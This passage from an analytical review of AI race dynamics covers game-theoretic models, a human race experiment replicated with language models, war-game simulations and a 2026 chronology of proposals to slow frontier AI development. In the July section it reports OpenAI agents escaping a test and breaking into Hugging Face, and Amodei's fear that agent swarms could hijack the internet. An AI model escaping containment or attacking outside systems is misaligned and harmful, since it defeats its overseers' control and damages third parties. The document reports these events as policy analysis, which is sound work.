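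The prize also differs. Tan's follower gets almost nothing from a safe AGI. With continuing profits, both firms already earn money that a catastrophe would end, and a firm that lets its rival catch up keeps earning. This matters because, in Tan's own formula, the pressure to go first disappears as the follower's share approaches one half.

Tan's comparison also leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example with a value of 30, suppose that both sides get zero if both wait, and that each has an even chance of going first if both try to deploy. A side that deploys while the other waits gets −6, a side that waits while the other deploys gets −20, and if both try to deploy, each gets −13 on average. Waiting is better if the rival is more than 54 percent likely to wait. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold falls to 4 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore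 does affect the decision, unless a side is certain its rival will deploy, because a larger catastrophe makes waiting the better choice even when the rival is less likely to wait.

Tan partly anticipates this objection. In a 2025 RAND paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race, and that once a race is under way each side should assume the other will continue. But this is an assumption about the rival, and verification might change it. Tan's forecast that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race is too strong for the same reason. Such a disaster could make it easier for two hesitant rivals to stop, even if it did not reduce the incentive to beat a determined one.

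Most decisions in AI so far fit the model with adjustable speeds. Companies train and sell one system after another, and the company in second place still earns revenue. Tan's model would fit the last step before a decisive advantage, if there is one. A leader that expects such a step has a reason to start pacing well before it, while holding back is still reversible.

### What a common rule would change

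Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between racing and slowing down together. In the model, three laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety, chooses what share to use for making models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

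Slowing down gives safety research more time, but if only one of three laboratories slows, the total hazard falls by a third as much as if all three did. For each month of delay, that laboratory loses 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less, and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by about 8.3 percent, three times the laboratory's total loss of 2.75 percent. Under a common rule, no laboratory loses ground to a rival, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

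| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

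If every laboratory also had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the risk would be 4.1 percent under a common rule and 53.6 percent in a race. In the race, the laboratories respond to the extra safety work by going faster, which cancels part of its benefit. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the laboratories.

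One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. But when one laboratory slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

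Many of these figures are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how much slower and safer a common rule would make a race of that speed and danger, but does not predict how fast laboratories will race. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

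The 69-month path is also an odd policy, because computing power doubles every six months in the model and so grows almost 3,000-fold while the laboratories hardly use it for research. Each laboratory would be strongly tempted to cheat. By Gan's formula, one that secretly used 5 percent of its computing power for research from the start would finish in about 33 months, three years before its rivals, and would be favored over each of them by about 15 to 1.

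Gan's laboratories each choose one share for the whole period, so they cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, and they sustain pacing by slowing down on condition that the others do and speeding up when they catch one cheating. Gan's model may therefore understate how much rivals who can watch each other would slow down without a binding rule. It also suggests that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave out some research and also reach foreign rivals.

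### How people behave in a simple race

All four models assume that competitors calculate well. To see how people actually behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online. Each volunteer played a company, and in every round both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average.

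The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner, unlike a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In an average race, two players who always play safe can expect about 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect about 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. In the 90 percent group, two players therefore do much worse if they are always unsafe, but a single unsafe round is still tempting. Against a rival who always plays safe, it is enough to win the prize by half a step, and in a nine-round race it adds a risk of only 10 percent, even in that group.

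The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60. Their attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. (The 10 percent group was a later addition.)

The findings about competition come from an exploratory post hoc analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. If the players were level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 83 percent. When both had just played safe, each step the participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

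The evidence for the second effect, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored participants' first moves. It also seems to depend on the participant's previous move. After an unsafe move, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

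The experiment does not test Tan's claim, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks and won. It is also weak evidence about governments or companies, which decide in groups and have far more at stake. It is more relevant to pacing, which works only if rivals respond to what the other side does. The volunteers did respond, which helps restraint last when both players start out acting safely but spreads recklessness once one of them acts unsafely.

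Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When this tendency was strong, the model predicted almost constant recklessness at a maximum risk of 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent. People showed no such change. The model fitted their behaviour best when a strategy's success had little effect on whether players copied it.

### The same race played by language models

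In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, several of them small and cheap, play the same game. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

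Most of the difference between people and models doesn't show in the average. Individual people ranged from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe, while most of the models each kept to their own narrow pattern. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5-nano would do.

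Instructions affected the models' choices more than the state of the race did. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive rather than a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their choices.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model showed the steady rise that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would predict, but this was a poor test because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Without an assigned personality, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. With a risk-loving personality,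 it was unsafe more often in the lead than in last place, probably because unsafe moves had put it in the lead.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on an eighth, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of two code letters that stood for the moves, although the game was the same. The results show that a company cannot assume AI agents making its competitive decisions will behave like people, or like one another. The results are no substitute for evidence about how laboratories or governments would act.

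### Forty-three simulated races

Companies and governments can also steal from each other, form alliances and go to war, which players in these small games cannot do. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the next decade or so of AI, allows all of this. Two teams usually play the United States and China, and two more play technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policies without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens.

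*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in practice. Companies then sided with their own governments, which split the game into an American and a Chinese bloc. Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events, and the teams often reached very advanced AI at the same time. When one bloc was clearly about to win, the other often took military action to stop it from deploying its system. Chip shortages slowed the race but did not stop it, and they made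 the world less stable.

Cooperation was difficult, and governments usually brought it about through nationalisation or partnerships with companies. Deception was common even after the teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. Still, good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

These patterns are useful for finding moves that the formal models omit, but they cannot show how likely those moves are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many times each pattern occurred. They relied on the memories of three facilitators, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. These facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and co-wrote the paper. Many players already worried about AI risk, and none faced real consequences for starting a war.

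As they ran the games, the facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war between the great powers. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" a race if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states, and came to think it critical to guarantee the autonomy of democratic and undemocratic governments alike. Like Tan's shared prize, such a guarantee would make coming second less dangerous, but the winner would have to keep its promise even when it was strong enough to break it.

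## 2026: attempts to slow the race

In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies began asking for the kind of coordination that players of *Intelligence Rising* had found difficult, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. By early December, none of this had produced a binding limit on how fast anyone could develop AI.

### May: a longer lead first, then talks

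On 14 May Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper about competition with China that describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying its models by distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it has done neither, and China is close enough to overtake. Anthropic put the actual lead at "at least several months".

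Anthropic wanted the United States to have a longer lead partly for safety reasons. When laboratories are equally advanced, they feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thought that safety talks with China would go best while the United States was far ahead.

The historical evidence for that last claim is mixed. America's ability to outbuild Britain and Japan helped produce the Washington treaty. But the Soviet Union resisted the Baruch Plan and the freeze of 1964 while it was behind, and accepted limits on missile launchers only once it had roughly caught up. A large lead helps if the follower prefers a guaranteed second place to an open race. Anthropic's paper describes second place as dangerous for democracies, and Chinese leaders may think it equally dangerous for China to come second to the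 United States.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questioned seven of the paper's assumptions. His main objection was that having the best model a year or two early may matter very little, since electricity took decades to change armies, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics. If AI also takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because China would have time to build a chip industry that later controls could not reach.

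Supporters of Anthropic's view can reply that AI may soon speed up its own development. Ding answered that organisations would still adapt slowly. For example, a small OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up after the AI. This example is now weaker evidence about AI research, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that such research had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. The example is still relevant to armies and ordinary businesses.

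Ding also doubted that a large American lead would make AI safer, citing the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the sentence Ding quoted is about the number of teams, and in that model a leader whose advantage is known can take more precautions when it is further ahead. The model by Stafford and colleagues supports Ding better, because in it a gap can be more dangerous than a tie if the rivals are hostile enough.

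Ding's last point matters most for any agreement. Chips that report how their owners use them could help verify a slowdown, but tighter chip controls make China less likely to cooperate with such monitoring. China would have to trust American-designed hardware to report accurately and reveal nothing else. Huawei's replacements for the chips China cannot buy would not contain that hardware.

### June: a pause if everyone else stops

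Three weeks later Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The company wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports that Anthropic would consider a pause meaningful only if several well-funded laboratories close to the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms and each could verify that the others had stopped.

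Anthropic said a slowdown faced obstacles because training runs were "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever continued in secret could inherit the lead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had relied on infrastructure and trust that took decades to build, and Anthropic did not think the world had that long.

The condition fits a trust dilemma. But Goldstein points out that the report never mentions China, even though no worldwide pause could work without it. Anthropic's May paper had proposed restricting China's supply of chips, and the June report proposed an agreement that would need China's consent, but neither explained how to do both.

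Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai read the June proposal as part of a long-term effort to strengthen Anthropic's market position. It traced a safety narrative through the company's defence contracts, cybersecurity work and lobbying, starting with a version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers in 2025. This explanation is commercial, but the same facts support a strategic one. The proposal can easily look like containment to Beijing, because it comes from a company that works for the American military and wants to limit China's chips, and it asks everyone to stop while American models are ahead.

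Americans have a similar suspicion about China. Goldstein writes that China has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to blunt the American advantage. If each government thinks the other's concern about safety is a tactic, stating that concern does little to reassure either of them. A step that an aggressor would be reluctant to take would be more convincing.

A government can act quickly against a domestic company. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security without explaining the danger. The models were off the market for 20 days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The order restricted who could use the models but did not address how fast Anthropic developed the next ones.

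### Two draft agreements

Two groups had meanwhile drafted possible terms for a US-China agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published its draft in November 2025. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Members would also monitor runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. The ban would last until somebody could show how to build superintelligence safely.

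MIRI's draft would allow existing AI products to continue, but any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. In practice, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned level. Anyone trying to reach it in a few months would have to hide hundreds of chips.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, because counting chips is not enough if researchers find ways to do more with fewer of them. This ban is the weakest part of the draft. Governments can track advanced chips from the start because a few factories make nearly all of them, but a new algorithm can begin as an idea in one person's head. MIRI would rely on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. Members could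 impose sanctions on a country that built dangerous AI anyway and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its facilities.

Both superpowers would stop together under this plan, but they would give up different things. The United States would lose its technological lead, as the drafters acknowledge, and would hold most of the chips placed under supervision. China would have to admit foreign inspectors. The drafters also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, a risk that has led governments to refuse inspectors before.

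The second proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It is a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

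Plan A restricts dangerous progress in algorithms but does not dismantle the chip industry. Keeping the industry helps enforcement because any hidden stock of chips would be comparatively small. For example, 100,000 hidden chips equivalent to H100s would be less than half a percent of what Nvidia will produce in 2026, so if the other side discovered the project, it could respond with a far larger legal stock. If the world had stopped making advanced chips years earlier, the same hidden stock might be the most powerful anywhere. But a large legal stock also makes it easier for a government to abandon the agreement suddenly and race with all its resources.

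A limit on research speed is also harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Under such a cap, nobody has to prove that a particular model is safe or dangerous, but somebody still has to decide what counts as research.

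Lifland thinks the United States should move first by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try to negotiate Plan A or an agreement like MIRI's. If China turned out to be determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

An American pause before negotiations would reverse the order of the Baruch Plan, in which the Soviet Union would have gone first. The United States would give up some of its lead by pausing, so the pause would be more convincing than a speech. It would also be reversible, so the United States would not have to trust China for long. But negotiators would have only about as much time as the American lead lasted. If the lead was six months and the talks failed after four, the United States would resume with perhaps two months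 of its lead left. China might drag out the talks to use up that lead.

### July: employees ask for the means to slow down

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

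A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it, and The Decoder reports that Amodei was one of them. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

In the *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories said that automated research might accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that society might need the option of buying time. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They did not ask anyone to stop, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

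This request was much easier to sign than the open letter of 2023, which called for every laboratory to stop within weeks and included no way to check that they had. People who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that it would be useful to be able to, and The Decoder notes that the signatories disagreed with one another. The tools would help with verification, the obstacle Anthropic had stressed in June, but they would not change what a company gained by racing until somebody used them.

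Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI executives joined G7 leaders at their summit in France, and the UN gathered its 193 member states in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Brookings (2026) concluded that the summer's summits showed a widening divide between the United States and China.

### September: Amodei's plan and its critics

By early September, senior people in rival laboratories were making similar arguments. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies adopted shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

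On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and called for an immediate slowdown. He gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to accelerate by helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

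His plan had three steps. In the first, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

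Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. In October it gave six staff members of the evaluator METR this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. As Fudenberg and Koh suggested, evaluators inside several companies could make it harder for any of those companies to race in secret. The evaluators do not yet give American companies any information about Chinese ones.

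The second step runs into competition law, since rivals who agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel. More trust between the companies would not remove this obstacle, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down.

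These endorsements matter if the companies are in a trust dilemma. In the earlier example with five laboratories, each would hold back only if it thought each of the others was at least 76 percent likely to do the same. Hearing rivals say that they want to slow down should raise that estimate. But a company that planned to keep racing could say the same thing, and would benefit if the others believed it. OpenAI had offered slightly better evidence in August, when it said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. According to Berkowitz, Anthropic had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone had any value.

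Anthropic was by then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics suspected that it wanted to protect its position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

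Karpf objects to who would set the pace, and a law written by a legislature would address much of that objection. Whether Palihapitiya's objection holds depends on the rules. Compulsory audits and evaluators would cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders. A limit on the use of the most advanced models would mostly restrain whoever was ahead and let the others catch up. Amodei later proposed both kinds of rule.

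### How much time a lead can buy

Another objection was that slowing down would help China. Leavy (2026) made this argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised President Trump, who had posted repeatedly that week that whoever won AI would win everything.

The strength of the objection depends on the length of the lead. In May Anthropic estimated the lead at several months or more. In December Lifland wrote that it was far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thought necessary. These estimates are uncertain because a Chinese model can be close on some tasks and far behind on others, and because laboratories keep unreleased models private.

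If the American lead is six months and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. By then the Americans are six months behind where they would otherwise have been. If they slow to a quarter of full speed, the lead lasts only eight months, but the delay is the same. A country that slows down alone can therefore gain at most as much time as the length of its lead before its rival catches up.

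Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" for safety work. A lead of several months is too short for this, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted in May would be about right. The two positions are more compatible than they first seem, because the longer lead would allow time for the slowdown.

The calculation also assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by distilling American models, and a slower leader leaves them less to copy. If half of China's progress comes from copying, China would slow to three quarters of its current speed when the Americans halve theirs. The six-month lead would then last two years, and the delay would grow to a year. If the United States also stopped the copying, China would move at half speed whatever the Americans did, and American companies could match that speed indefinitely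 without losing any of their lead.

This is the best argument for combining pacing with controls on chips and distillation, as Amodei does. The argument would fail if China responded by working harder, which a government might well do if it saw its rival slowing down and thought it could now win. The controls would also make an agreement with China harder to reach, and without an agreement the slowdown can last only as long as the lead does.

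A long lead can also make the leader less interested in an agreement, as the nuclear monopoly did for the United States in 1946. With a lead of a few months, the United States has less to lose from stopping on equal terms, but also less time to discover that China has not stopped. But the closer China thinks it is to catching up, the less attractive it will find a deal that keeps it in second place.

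### The Trump–Xi summit and the White House Accord

Two research groups wanted the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss pacing at their meeting that month. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), hoped they would define urgent safety concerns and share safety research. The Institute for Progress recommended using the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

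The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping had a more modest result. According to the White House fact sheet of 25 September, the two governments would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

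The official name is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI. This could cause confusion, because an agreement to delay superintelligence in the usual sense would first have to separate it from ordinary AI, and using one name for both makes that harder.

The incident channel could prevent a crisis if agents from an American laboratory escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's did to an American company. Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless it quickly received a believable explanation. To be believable, the explanation would probably have to include details the laboratory would rather keep secret, so the two sides would have to decide in advance what they were willing to reveal.

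Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits how fast anyone builds AI. They also do nothing about the commitment problem, since a government that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly strong will not feel safe just because the two can talk. But officials who meet regularly can find out which inspections the other side would tolerate. American and Soviet negotiators spent years on that question before 1987, and AI negotiators had barely begun to work on it.

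Four days after the fact sheet, Trump and American company heads signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

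Auditors could make a later speed limit easier to enforce, but the Accord contains no such limit, and it binds no Chinese company.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry responded to American controls by proposing its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that install restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

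The rules may keep some dangerous systems out of the wrong hands, which both governments say they want. The rules do not slow development inside China. They could also complicate a bargain in which each side rewards the other's restraint by sharing useful technology, because both governments now require permission to export certain technology.

### November: a speed limit of 14 days

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. The fifth element would slow self-improvement by making a company that had trained a significantly more capable model wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models.

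The waiting period targets the process that worried Amodei most, and it would be easier to check than a general promise to be careful. An evaluator with access to a company's systems could see whether researchers were using the new model, without having to decide whether the model was safe. A company might still divide a large advance into several small ones and argue that no model was "significantly" better than the last.

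Lifland's group estimated that applying the wait to every improved model from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. The delays are small for a wait of two or three months per model because researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime.

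Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. If it did this throughout the takeoff, the group's two milestones would come about two and four weeks later. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this second measure delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

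Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scornfully wrote that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed by the announcement, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it.

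The China objection applies little to what Anthropic has actually done, because four weeks is a small part of a lead of several months. It applies more strongly to the proposed legal wait, which could delay American companies alone by up to five months and use up most of the lead. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

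Lifland objects because he does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe. If they need many years, no slowdown confined to American companies can last long enough. Whether the United States needs an agreement with China therefore depends heavily on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", and he treats coordination with China as useful but harder to achieve than the other steps.

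In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wrote that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the pause Anthropic described in June, this promise does not depend on what other laboratories do. It has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2018 charter, because the company that would have to stop also decides whether the condition has been met.
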